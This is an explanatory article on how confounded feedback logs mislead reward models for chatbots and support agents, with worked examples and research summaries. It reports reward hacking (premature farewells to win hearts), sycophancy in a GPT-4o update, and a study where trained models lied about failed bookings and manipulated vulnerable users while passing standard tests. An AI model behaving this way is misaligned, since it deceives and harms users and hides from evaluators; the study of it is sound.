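The phrase appears to add 78 percentage points, although it came after the fix and so could not have caused it. If chats were randomly paired as before, the chat with the phrase would win 99.4% of the pairs in which only one chat contained it. Training on these labels would strongly reward a model for telling customers that their problem is sorted when it isn't.

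Comparing chats of equal difficulty removed the whole error when difficulty was the confounder. Here it leaves a gap of 51 points among easy chats and 86 among hard ones, because the phrase follows the fix within each group. The company would need to know whether the problem was already fixed when the agent wrote the phrase. Among chats where the problem was already fixed, all 630 with the phrase and all 70 without it count as resolved, so the apparent effect disappears. But the company can't tell when the fix happened from a log that records only the final outcome.

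### Hearts and farewells at Meta

The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions, a small version of Meta's Llama 3 with its output layer replaced, shows how this can happen in a real product. They chose hearts partly because users who left them were more likely to be active in the second week after their first visit. This correlation was stronger for hearts than for thumbs-up clicks, after controlling for first-day use of the chatbot.

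The model predicted hearts well. In conversations collected after its training data, it ranked a reply that received a heart above one that didn't about 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that those versions had produced in live tests. However, these tests measure prediction, and a phrase that follows success can predict it very well without causing it.

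When the researchers read through the training data, they found that users often left a heart as a closing note. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The chatbot then began to say goodbye more often as they increased the weight on hearts in training:

| Weight on hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72% | – |
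| 0.1 | 2.0% | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | +28% |

Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a question, such as an offer of further help. The version with the largest weight sometimes closed conversations for no reason, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" One user typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye each time. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, where a model raises its score by exploiting features that don't make its replies better. The largest-weight version's average score on the separate helpfulness reward fell by 16%.

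The live test covered at least a million prompts per version. The researchers randomly assigned versions of the chatbot but not farewells, so the effect of farewells alone remains unknown.

Farewells may coincide with satisfaction without causing it. A user gets what they wanted and says thanks, the chatbot says goodbye, and the user leaves a heart for the help. Saying goodbye to a user who is still waiting for an answer would then not make them more satisfied.

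A farewell may also prompt the heart. Users may see the end of a conversation as the natural moment to react, or feel that "sending love" calls for a heart in return. In that case, more farewells would produce more hearts even if the chatbot had not become more useful.

In either case, the word "bye" can explain only a little of the 28% increase. Even if adding it to a reply doubled the chance of a heart, using it in an extra 2.1% of replies would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. This calculation leaves out farewells that don't use the word, such as "take care". Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and that the heart rate rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

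Ending conversations early could also raise the rate, because the test measured hearts per reply. Suppose a user leaves one heart at the end of a conversation with ten replies. If the chatbot ends that conversation after eight replies and the user still leaves one heart, the rate rises by 25%.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem that another team at Meta found in its AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team had models that predict user reactions, including hearts, thumbs-up clicks and whether the user writes again within ten minutes. They found that users typically click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "have a good night" are common. They concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. They used only the predictions of thumbs-up clicks and continued conversation,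 as additional scores for choosing which replies to include in the training data.

Using a different outcome as the label can reverse the error. A goodbye looks good if the label is a heart, but bad if the label is whether the user writes again, because many users stop writing once they have what they need. In both cases, the label reflects that the conversation was ending anyway.

### One outcome for many turns

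If an agent sends ten messages and the log records one outcome, the outcome does not show which messages helped. Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2021), in *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue*, made this point about scores for whole dialogues. To get a reward for each turn, they trained a model to score each turn and add up the scores. Training compared pairs of dialogues and adjusted the turn scores so that the dialogue with the better overall result had the higher total.

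But the credit can be divided in many ways that give the same total. If every successful chat contains both a correct diagnosis and "glad that's sorted", a model can fit the labels equally well by giving all the credit to the diagnosis, giving it all to the closing phrase, or splitting it between them. The closing phrase may be easier to learn, because agents close with the same few words while the diagnosis changes with each problem.

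The method worked well in its original setting, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations between people playing tourists and clerks. Adding it to an existing dialogue system raised the share of dialogues in which the system provided all the requested information from 74.9% to 85.6%. But the scores were computed automatically from the system's replies rather than taken from customers' reactions, so a customer's satisfaction could not both prompt a friendly closing and raise the score, as it can in a log of ratings.

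A heart is attached to a particular message, but Han and colleagues point out that the user may be reacting to an earlier reply or to the whole conversation. To test a related concern, they trained a reward model on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the public collection of preference labels, keeping only one reply from each pair and labeling it good or bad. The model therefore never saw two replies to the same prompt. It was only 3% less accurate at picking the better reply than one trained on full pairs.

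This shows that a reward model can learn from unpaired replies, but not that it can divide credit between turns, because the annotators who made the original labels judged the final reply itself. A user who leaves a heart may instead be rewarding something from five messages earlier.

Useful early messages can also get too little credit. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did react to the concrete answer that followed, so their model for predicting thumbs-up clicks favored long answers over clarifying questions. This bias also matters in customer service, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best agents asked more questions before offering a solution.

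### When mood is both an effect and a cause

To give an early message the right credit, a company has to account for how that message changed the rest of the conversation. This is difficult because a customer's mood halfway through a chat depends on what the agent has already said and also affects what the agent says next. Mood is then a time-varying confounder that earlier messages affect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* calls this intermediate confounding.

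A third hypothetical support desk has 2,000 chats. Agents begin a random half of them by summarizing the customer's problem. By the middle of the chat, 80% of customers who got a summary are calm, compared with 40% of the others. Agents then apologize to 25% of calm customers and 75% of upset ones. The apology raises the chance of resolution by 10 percentage points whatever the customer's mood, while the summary helps only by keeping customers calm.

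| | Chats with an apology | Of these, resolved | Chats without one | Of these, resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, calm (800) | 200 | 180 (90%) | 600 | 480 (80%) |
| Summary, upset (200) | 150 | 75 (50%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| No summary, calm (400) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| No summary, upset (600) | 450 | 225 (50%) | 150 | 60 (40%) |
| All (2,000) | 900 | 570 (63.3%) | 1,100 | 800 (72.7%) |

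If the company ignores mood, the apology appears to lower the resolution rate by 9.4 points, because agents mostly apologize to upset customers. Comparing customers in the same mood gives the correct effect of the apology, but it makes the summary appear useless, because within each mood the resolution rate is the same with or without a summary. Overall, agents resolved 75.5% of chats with a summary and 61.5% of those without. Since the summaries were assigned at random, this 14-point difference is a real effect. The comparison within moods misses it because the summary works by changing the customer's mood, which the comparison holds constant.

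Neither approach can show what would happen if agents used both messages in every chat instead of neither. The true effect is 26 points. Comparing chats that contained both messages with chats that contained neither gives 6.2 points, and the same comparison among customers in the same mood gives 10.

Adjusting for mood can also introduce an error. Suppose some customers are more patient, and patience affects both their mood and the outcome. Customers who stayed calm without a summary are then probably more patient than those who stayed calm with one. Comparing these two groups would make the summary look worse than it is, even though summaries were assigned at random. Statisticians call this collider bias because the effects of the summary and of patience meet at mood.

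### The g-formula for two turns

The epidemiologist James Robins developed a method for this problem in medicine, where a patient's condition depends on earlier treatment and influences later treatment. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook, dates the general theory to Robins's work from 1986 onward. For a chat with two turns, let T₁ be 1 if the agent gives the summary and 0 if not, let M be the customer's mood after it, and let T₂ be 1 if the agent apologizes and 0 if not. Y(t₁, t₂) is the outcome the chat would have if the agent made those two choices. Robins's g-formula is

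E[Y(t₁, t₂)] = Σ P(M = m | T₁ = t₁) · E[Y | T₁ = t₁, M = m, T₂ = t₂], where the sum is over all moods m.

The formula takes the resolution rate for each mood and weights it by how common that mood is after the chosen first message. At the third desk, it gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 for chats with both messages and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56 for chats with neither. The difference, 26 points, is the true effect. Ordinary adjustment gives only 10 points because it uses the same mix of moods in both cases, as if the summary had no effect on mood.

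The formula needs a separate assumption of no unmeasured confounding at each turn, which *Causal Inference* calls sequential exchangeability:

- At the first turn, the agent's choice must be independent of the potential outcomes Y(t₁, t₂). The random summaries guarantee this. In an ordinary log, the assumption would have to hold among chats with the same recorded circumstances at the start.
- At the second turn, the agent's choice must be independent of the potential outcomes among chats with the same first message and the same mood.

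Under the first assumption, E[Y(t₁, t₂)] equals the average of Y(t₁, t₂) among chats where the agent chose t₁. The company can then split those chats by mood and weight each mood by its frequency among them. Under the second assumption, the average within each mood is the same if the company keeps only the chats where the agent then chose t₂. By consistency, that average equals the average logged outcome in those chats, and overlap at each turn ensures that such chats exist.

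These assumptions allow for unmeasured differences in patience, as long as patience affects the agent's second choice only through the recorded mood. They fail if the agent notices something else that affects the outcome, such as impatience in the customer's voice on a call that the company logs only as text. According to *Causal Inference*, observational data cannot show whether this has happened.

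*An Introduction to G Methods* (Naimi, Cole and Kennedy, 2017) gives a medical example with similar errors. In its hypothetical data on a million people with HIV, patients may receive treatment at two points, and doctors measure the amount of virus in the blood before the second. Treatment at both points raises the count of one type of immune cell by 50.0 per cubic millimeter compared with no treatment. Ignoring the virus measurement gives an estimate of 60.9, and ordinary adjustment for it gives 42.6. The g-formula gives the correct 50.0.

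A real chat has many more turns, and customers' replies vary in many more ways than calm or upset. A company therefore cannot calculate a separate average for every possible sequence of messages and has to use statistical models instead. The software package *gfoRmula* does this for medical and other data that follow people over time. For conversations, the company would need one model of how customers respond to each message and another of how the conversation ends. Naimi and colleagues warn that an error in any of the models can bias the result.

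### Simpler remedies

A company might avoid much of this work by studying only the beginning of each conversation. The agent's first message cannot be a response to a later success, so this would exclude "glad that's sorted" and most farewells. It would also give the correct 14-point effect of the summary at the third desk, given how agents currently use apologies. But it would not measure the effect of the apology, and a reward model trained only on openings would have to extrapolate to score anything said later.

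Zhang and colleagues consider this a limited solution because it reduces the customer's influence on the agent's behavior without removing it. Fresh and Shin (2026) explain in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that a researcher can measure the effect of an opening message by assigning it at random. But if the other person writes first, the agent's opening is already a reply. In customer support, the customer usually writes first, so an agent's cheerful greeting may be a response to an easy question.

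Zhang and colleagues' solution is to measure an agent's habits and results on separate conversations. This works for comparing agents but cannot produce a label for a single reply.

Another option is to compare different replies to the same conversation up to that point. For "glad that's sorted", the company would compare only chats in which the problem was already fixed. At the third desk, it would compare apologies among customers with the same mood and the same opening, which correctly gives 10 points. The company has to do this separately for each message and adjust only for what came before that message. If it adjusted for the later mood when judging the summary, it would again remove the summary's effect.

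Fresh and Shin define the effect of a message in this way. Estimating it requires consistency, no unmeasured confounding and overlap among conversations with the same history. Consistency can fail because the meaning of words depends on context. In their example, a chatbot's claim to understand someone's concern may seem sincere after a respectful exchange but sarcastic after several dismissive replies.

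They doubt that a conversation's history will usually be enough to remove confounding, because people's beliefs and engagement can affect both later messages and the outcome. This concern is serious for human agents, who may know things the log doesn't contain, but less serious for an AI model whose replies depend only on the recorded text and chance. Such a model can respond to a customer's impatience only if the text shows it, so its choice of reply is random among conversations with exactly the same text.

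Two long conversations almost never have the same text, so a company has to group similar histories, for instance by topic and mood. If the grouping leaves out something that influenced both the reply and the outcome, the confounding returns.

Giving a reward model the conversation history does not avoid this difficulty. Han and colleagues' model received the earlier turns, yet it still gave high scores to some premature farewells. In one example, the higher-scoring reply to a user's greeting said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. Chatbots presumably seldom answered greetings that way before this training, so the log would have contained little evidence of how users react to it. Nie and colleagues also found that their models relied too much on the user's mood in earlier turns and too little on the quality of the latest reply.

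## Outcomes that are missing or stand for something else

At the three hypothetical support desks, every chat had a recorded outcome, and "resolved" meant that the customer's problem was gone. In real logs, outcomes are often missing because many customers leave without rating anything, and a chat can count as resolved although the customer still has the problem.

### When only some customers leave a rating

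Suppose 1,000 customers finish a chat and 600 of them are satisfied. If 40% of the satisfied customers and 10% of the rest leave a rating, there will be 240 positive ratings and 40 negative ones. That makes 85.7% of the ratings positive, although only 60% of the customers are satisfied.

Now suppose agents end their chats by asking for a rating, which raises the response rate to 60% among satisfied customers but leaves it at 10% among the others.

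| | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | 600 | 600 |
| Positive ratings | 240 | 360 |
| Negative ratings | 40 | 40 |
| No rating | 720 | 600 |
| Positive share of ratings | 85.7% | 90% |
| Positive share of all chats | 24% | 36% |

The share of positive ratings rises to 90%, although no one is better served. If a log contained both groups of chats and the company randomly paired positively rated chats with negatively rated ones, the chat with the request would be the positively rated one in 60% of the pairs in which only one chat contained it.

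The company could instead keep all the chats and count silence as dislike, much as Han and colleagues labeled replies without a heart 0. This makes the error worse, because the request now appears to raise success from 24% to 36% of chats and would win 64% of such pairs.

A short formula shows when leaving out the silent chats does no harm. If s is the share of satisfied customers, r₁ their response rate and r₀ the response rate of the rest, then

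positive ratings / negative ratings = s / (1 − s) × r₁ / r₀

The request raises the number of positive ratings for each negative one from 1.5 × 4 = 6 to 1.5 × 6 = 9. A request that doubled both response rates would leave r₁/r₀ unchanged, so the share of positive ratings would stay at 6/7, or 85.7%. A request that raised both rates by 20 percentage points would look harmful because it would lower the share to 75%. Counting silence as dislike would reward all three requests.

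In a causal graph of this example, satisfaction and the request each have an arrow to leaving a rating. Satisfaction and the request are unrelated across all 2,000 chats, but they become related among the rated chats because the request brings in extra ratings only from satisfied customers. This is collider bias, which also arose when a company compared customers in the same mood. Selecting chats by a common effect, here leaving a rating, creates a false association, whereas holding a confounder constant removes one. Assigning the request at random would not help if the company still looked only at customers who left a rating.

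Response rates can differ this much in practice. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) covers about 170,000 chats with Samsung's customer service, where agents typically ended a chat by asking the customer to take a survey. Only 16.2% of customers did, while 29% of texters rated Crisis Text Line. Of the Samsung customers who responded, 79.7% rated the chat average or better.

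The researchers trained a neural network to predict dissatisfaction from the text and timing of rated chats, then applied it to the unrated ones to estimate what those customers thought. It classified only 45.5% of the unrated chats as average or better. Together, these figures imply that about 25% of satisfied customers and about 7% of dissatisfied ones responded, a ratio close to the one in the example.

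The size of the gap is uncertain. The network correctly classified about 81% of the rated chats it had not seen, but nobody knows how the customers who left no rating felt. Three people judged whether the customer was dissatisfied in each of 100 unrated chats, and their majority verdicts agreed only modestly with the network's (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The method also assumes that dissatisfied customers who skip the survey write their chat messages like those who complain in it.

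### Estimating what silent users thought

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* tries to correct for silence during the training of the reward model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) named their method ImplicitRM. It is meant for marks that users leave in passing, such as copying a chatbot's reply. These marks pose two problems:

- There are no certain negatives, because a user may like a reply and still not copy it.
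- Users differ in their readiness to respond. They often copy a good answer to a factual question but seldom copy a line of casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

Methods for data without confirmed negatives often assume that every unmarked reply is equally likely to be good, but the second problem makes that assumption false.

ImplicitRM treats a mark as the product of two hidden facts, whether the user liked the reply and whether the user was ready to respond. That gives four groups of replies, and only those that a ready user liked receive a mark. One network estimates the probability s that a user likes a given reply, and a second estimates the probability r that the user is ready to respond to it. The probability that an unmarked reply was liked anyway is then

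s(1 − r) / (1 − sr)

Training counts each marked reply as liked and splits each unmarked one between liked and disliked according to this probability. It alternates between recalculating these shares and updating the two networks.

In the earlier example, this can remove the credit for a rating request if the mark is a positive rating. Without the request, s is 0.6 and r is 0.4, so each of the 760 chats without a positive rating counts as about 47% liked. That adds 360 satisfied customers to the 240 who left a positive rating, for a total of 600. With the request, s is still 0.6 but r is 0.6, so each of the 640 unmarked chats counts as 37.5% liked. That adds 240 to the 360 who left a positive rating. The total is again 600, so the request gets no credit.

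Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective computed from every user's true preference. The proof requires the estimated probabilities of the four groups to be correct. The underlying model also assumes that a mark always signals liking, which a misclick would violate. It further assumes that liking and readiness are independent given the text of the prompt and reply, but delighted users may well respond more readily than mildly pleased ones.

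Even if these assumptions hold, the company can learn only the product sr from a log. Positive ratings would also rise from 24% to 36% of chats if the request raised satisfaction from 60% to 90% and left readiness at 40%. Both explanations fit the log, so the company needs outside information, such as a survey that nearly everyone answers, to choose between them. Without it, the estimated split between satisfaction and readiness depends on how the networks are built and trained.

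The experiments used three public datasets in which every reply had a quality or safety label. The researchers hid some of the labels to imitate missing feedback, trained reward models on the rest, and compared the models' scores with the true labels of new examples. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the scores explain.

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
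|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Older techniques therefore also provide most of the gain over the simplest method. The correction matters most when feedback is scarce. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over counting silence as dislike was about 0.65 when 10% of good replies received a mark, and about 0.10 when 90% did. Better reward scores also led to safer models. On a test called WildGuardMix, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gave safe replies 88% of the time when trained with ImplicitRM's reward model and 77% when trained with the simplest method's.

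But the simulated users were simpler than real ones. Wang and colleagues hid positive labels at random to reach the response rate they wanted, so every good reply was equally likely to keep its label. The experiments therefore do not cover phrases, such as a request for a rating, that make some good replies more likely than others to get a positive label.

### When users' comments helped training

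Users who don't rate a reply may still comment on it in their next message, which can show what was wrong. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether such comments improve a model in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They used conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which was collected on a website where people compare chatbots. In 109 conversations they labeled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and little of it was positive.

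Praise also came from an unusual selection of users. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the chatbot for answering an improper request rather than refusing. Many of the praised LMSYS conversations were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users encouraged the model when it complied. But in WildChat, the requests that led to praise were of higher quality than average. Praise can therefore reflect different behavior in different logs.

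The researchers trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. First they used praise and complaints to label replies good or bad, and trained on these labels with KTO, a method that needs no paired replies. Then they had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write 20,000 new replies for each of three more training sets. For the first set it answered random requests, for the second it answered requests whose original replies had drawn complaints, and for the third it rewrote those original replies in light of the complaints. The results below are for WildChat, and higher scores are better.

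| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as marks | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, requests with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites using the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

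Using the complaints raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short, human-written test questions, but lowered them on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. On LMSYS data, both models again scored lower on WildBench with the rewrites than with new answers to the same requests, and only Vicuna scored higher on MT-Bench. Much of the improvement over the original models came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, since answers to random requests produced it too.

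Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. Their results on LMSYS data fit this explanation. A reward model scored the rewrite higher than the fresh answer in 48% of cases when it was given the user's complaint, but in only 19% when it was given the original request alone. A complaint often adds a wish that wasn't in the original request, and other users who make the same request may not share it.

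Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lies partly with tests that use language models to judge the answers. They planted errors in 2,000 answers and asked two models to improve them, with and without a simulated user's comment. The comment raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one. Yet when only the version written with the comment had fixed the error, a strong judge model preferred that version in 54.6% of cases for the larger model's answers and 80.9% for the smaller model's.

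They found a similar pattern in 1,000 real conversations, but the evidence there is weaker. A language model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its judgments agreed with a human's much less on real complaints (kappa 0.24) than on planted errors (0.81). They had also removed about half of the complaints beforehand because those expressed only a personal preference. Comments can therefore help repair a particular reply, but Liu and colleagues' results show that training on all of them can still make a model worse at other tasks.

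### A real effect on the wrong outcome

A judge model that prefers the uncorrected answer is a poor measure of quality, and the outcome a company records can be a poor measure of what customers need. This problem differs from confounding because a phrase may cause the recorded outcome and still leave the customer no better off, or worse off.

Intercom's definition of a resolution can include conversations that did not help the customer. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that Intercom counts a conversation with Fin, its AI agent, as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second kind an assumed resolution. It includes customers who leave because they are frustrated, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes them to a human. Intercom removes the resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation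 for more help, but not if they give up or phone instead.

The definition also treats questions and answers differently. If a customer falls silent after an answer from Fin, the conversation counts as resolved, but if the customer falls silent after a clarifying question, it does not. A model trained on this outcome would have a reason to answer early instead of asking. (Intercom's reported gain for Apex 2.0 was in confirmed resolutions, which exclude customers who simply left.)

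In a fourth hypothetical example, a support desk adds "this usually clears up by itself" to a random half of its 2,000 chats. The first answer fixes the problem for 600 of the 1,000 customers in each half. The added sentence makes the other 400 customers who see it less likely to ask again, and agents fix half of the problems that customers raise again.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
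|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the first answer | 600 | 600 |
| Customer asks again, then fixed | 150 | 75 |
| Customer asks again, not fixed | 150 | 75 |
| Customer leaves with the problem | 100 | 250 |
| Recorded as resolved | 850 (85%) | 925 (92.5%) |
| Actually fixed | 750 (75%) | 675 (67.5%) |

The sentence raises recorded resolutions by 7.5 percentage points and lowers real ones by the same amount. The desk assigned it at random, so there is no confounding, and the sentence causes both changes. An AI agent trained with a reward model that estimated the first effect perfectly would learn to send customers away without solving their problems.

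OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows that a randomized test can support the wrong decision for this reason. According to OpenAI, the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. Some testers felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company went ahead because of good results with users in A/B tests. Those tests could show that users reacted well to the new version, but not whether it was good for them.

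### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined how far a model will go when its reward is the user's approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, another language model played the users and rated the replies, and the researchers used KTO to train the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. About 128,000 different opening situations covered four kinds of use:

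- In *therapy talk*, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them.
- In *booking assistance*, the model tried to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed, and the user could not see the error.
- In *action advice*, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it.
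- In *political questions*, users approved of agreement with their views.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four. The model encouraged drug use and violence, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom approved of sound advice and a minority of whom approved of encouragement. Each conversation began with background suggesting that the user was either independent, or gullible and dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate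 advice. It still learned this when the background did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

When only 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. The trained model scored no worse on them than the original.

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was mixing standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

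The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini check conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that remained.

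The study used no real users, so it cannot show how often they reward such replies or how quickly a commercial model would learn to exploit them. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less given the 2% result, because a small vulnerable minority is enough for a model to learn the behavior. That is a reasonable defense of the mechanism, but it assumes the model can tell from the conversation who is vulnerable, and real users may give less obvious signs than the simulated ones did.

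Better causal inference would not have prevented this behavior, because encouraging a vulnerable user did cause a good rating. If a company compared replies only among users of the same type, it would remove confounding by type and learn more precisely which users respond well to encouragement. Consistency, no unmeasured confounding and overlap let a company compute E[Y(1)] for whatever outcome Y it has chosen, even if Y is a poor measure of what customers need.

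A badly chosen outcome has to be replaced. A support desk could check a week later whether the problem has come back, and OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But later outcomes are harder to collect. A customer who has given up on the company may not answer a follow-up survey, so the better measure may be missing for the people the agent failed.

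## How reward training absorbs and amplifies a false association

At the first hypothetical support desk, a phrase with no effect appeared to raise the resolution rate by 27 percentage points. We can use the same example to calculate how much the phrase would raise a reward model's score, and how much more often a language model trained on that reward would use it.

### What a reward model learns from confounded pairs

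Reward models trained on pairs usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each text a score r and assumes that text A beats text B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training looks for the scores that minimize the loss

L = −average of ln σ( r(preferred text) − r(rejected text) )

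Suppose the company again pairs resolved chats with unresolved ones at random. To keep the calculation simple, let the reward model see only whether a chat contains the phrase, so that its score is w with the phrase and 0 without it. The phrase appears in 472 of the 700 resolved chats and in 108 of the 300 unresolved ones. In 43.2% of pairs, only the preferred chat contains it, and in 11.7% only the rejected chat does. In the remaining pairs the two scores are equal whatever w is, so these pairs have no influence on it. The loss is therefore

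L(w) = −0.432 ln σ(w) − 0.117 ln σ(−w) + constant

It is lowest where σ(w) equals the share of informative pairs that the chat with the phrase wins, which is 79%. In terms of the original counts,

w = ln( (472 × 192) / (108 × 228) ) = ln 3.68 = 1.30

This is the log odds ratio. The odds of resolution are 472 to 108 with the phrase and 228 to 192 without it, so they are 3.68 times as high with the phrase. The correct value of w is 0, because the phrase has no effect on resolution.

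Pairing chats from different customers drives this result. If the company paired only chats of equal difficulty, w would be 0.

Comparisons across conversations can still be useful when people judge the text. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that comparing replies to different prompts improved reward models, especially when replies to the same prompt were very similar. Annotators can allow for a harder prompt when they compare replies, but a resolution flag records only that a chat ended well, even if it did so because the prompt was easy.

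A reward model can also avoid the error if it can detect how difficult each chat is. If the model had a second weight for easy chats, training on the same random pairs would set that weight to 2.60 and the phrase's weight to 0. Real reward models take the whole conversation as input, so the size of the error depends on how much of the difficulty shows in the text and how well the model detects it.

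### From a false score to a frequent phrase

Developers rarely train a language model on reward alone, because it could drift into strange text that happens to score well. They usually subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

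where β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the model starts by using the phrase in 58% of its replies, as the agents did, and does so regardless of difficulty. Since only the phrase earns reward, training has no reason to change anything else, and the problem reduces to choosing the share q of replies that contain it. If p is the starting share, the objective is

wq − β [ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ]

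Setting the derivative to zero gives

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × e^(w/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of using the phrase by e^(w/β). With w at 1.30, the result depends heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty strength β | Replies with the phrase after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 73% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 99.6% |

With the correct weight of 0, the share would stay at 58% in every row. Using the phrase more often resolves no additional chats, but at a penalty strength of 1 the average reward rises from 0.76 to 1.09, which would look like progress to anyone monitoring the training.

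Training also spreads the phrase to chats where agents seldom used it. If the model instead started out using the phrase as often as the agents did, in 80% of easy chats and 25% of hard ones, training with a penalty strength of 1 would raise those shares to 94% and 55%. The increase is larger in the hard chats, where the log has fewer examples of the phrase.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a general version of this result for any trait that a reply either has or lacks. Training makes the trait more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher among the starting model's replies with the trait than among those without it. Because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, a trait can spread even if replies with it score worse on average, provided a few score extremely well and the penalty is weak. In the paper's experiments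 on sycophancy, reward gaps were common and changed the model's behavior in every configuration tested.

Accuracy tests can miss this problem. Doubling every score leaves the ranking of replies unchanged, so accuracy on test pairs stays the same. But doubling the scores has the same effect on training as halving the penalty, which at the support desk would raise use of the phrase from 84% to 95%. For this reason, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that an irrelevant feature such as length can distort the size of rewards even when the reward model ranks replies accurately.

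Another common method generates several drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. If each draft has a 58% chance of containing the phrase and the drafts otherwise score the same, the highest-scoring of four contains it 97% of the time. A false weight of 0.01 would have the same effect here as one of 1.30, because only the order of the scores matters. In practice, other differences between drafts would usually outweigh a weight as small as 0.01.

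Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions, using best-of-four selection and a KL penalty. As the weight on hearts grew, the chatbot said goodbye more often, but the average length of its replies changed by no more than 2%. The researchers had made sure that their reward model's scores correlated only weakly with length.

### A greeting that only marked Mondays

It is usually hard to know how much of a phrase's score is false. Loghmani avoided this problem by adding a phrase to text that people had already judged. The text came from Academia Stack Exchange, a forum where users ask about academic life and vote on each other's answers. Answers posted on Mondays scored slightly higher, so Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to them. The voters never saw the greeting, so it could not have affected the scores.

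The experiment used 33,194 answers, 15% of them written on a Monday. Loghmani first fine-tuned a small language model to imitate answers from the forum, then trained it by direct preference optimization on 11,886 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. On new questions, the word "Happy" appeared in 13.7% of outputs after the first stage, close to the share of Monday answers in the data, and in 21.2% after the second.

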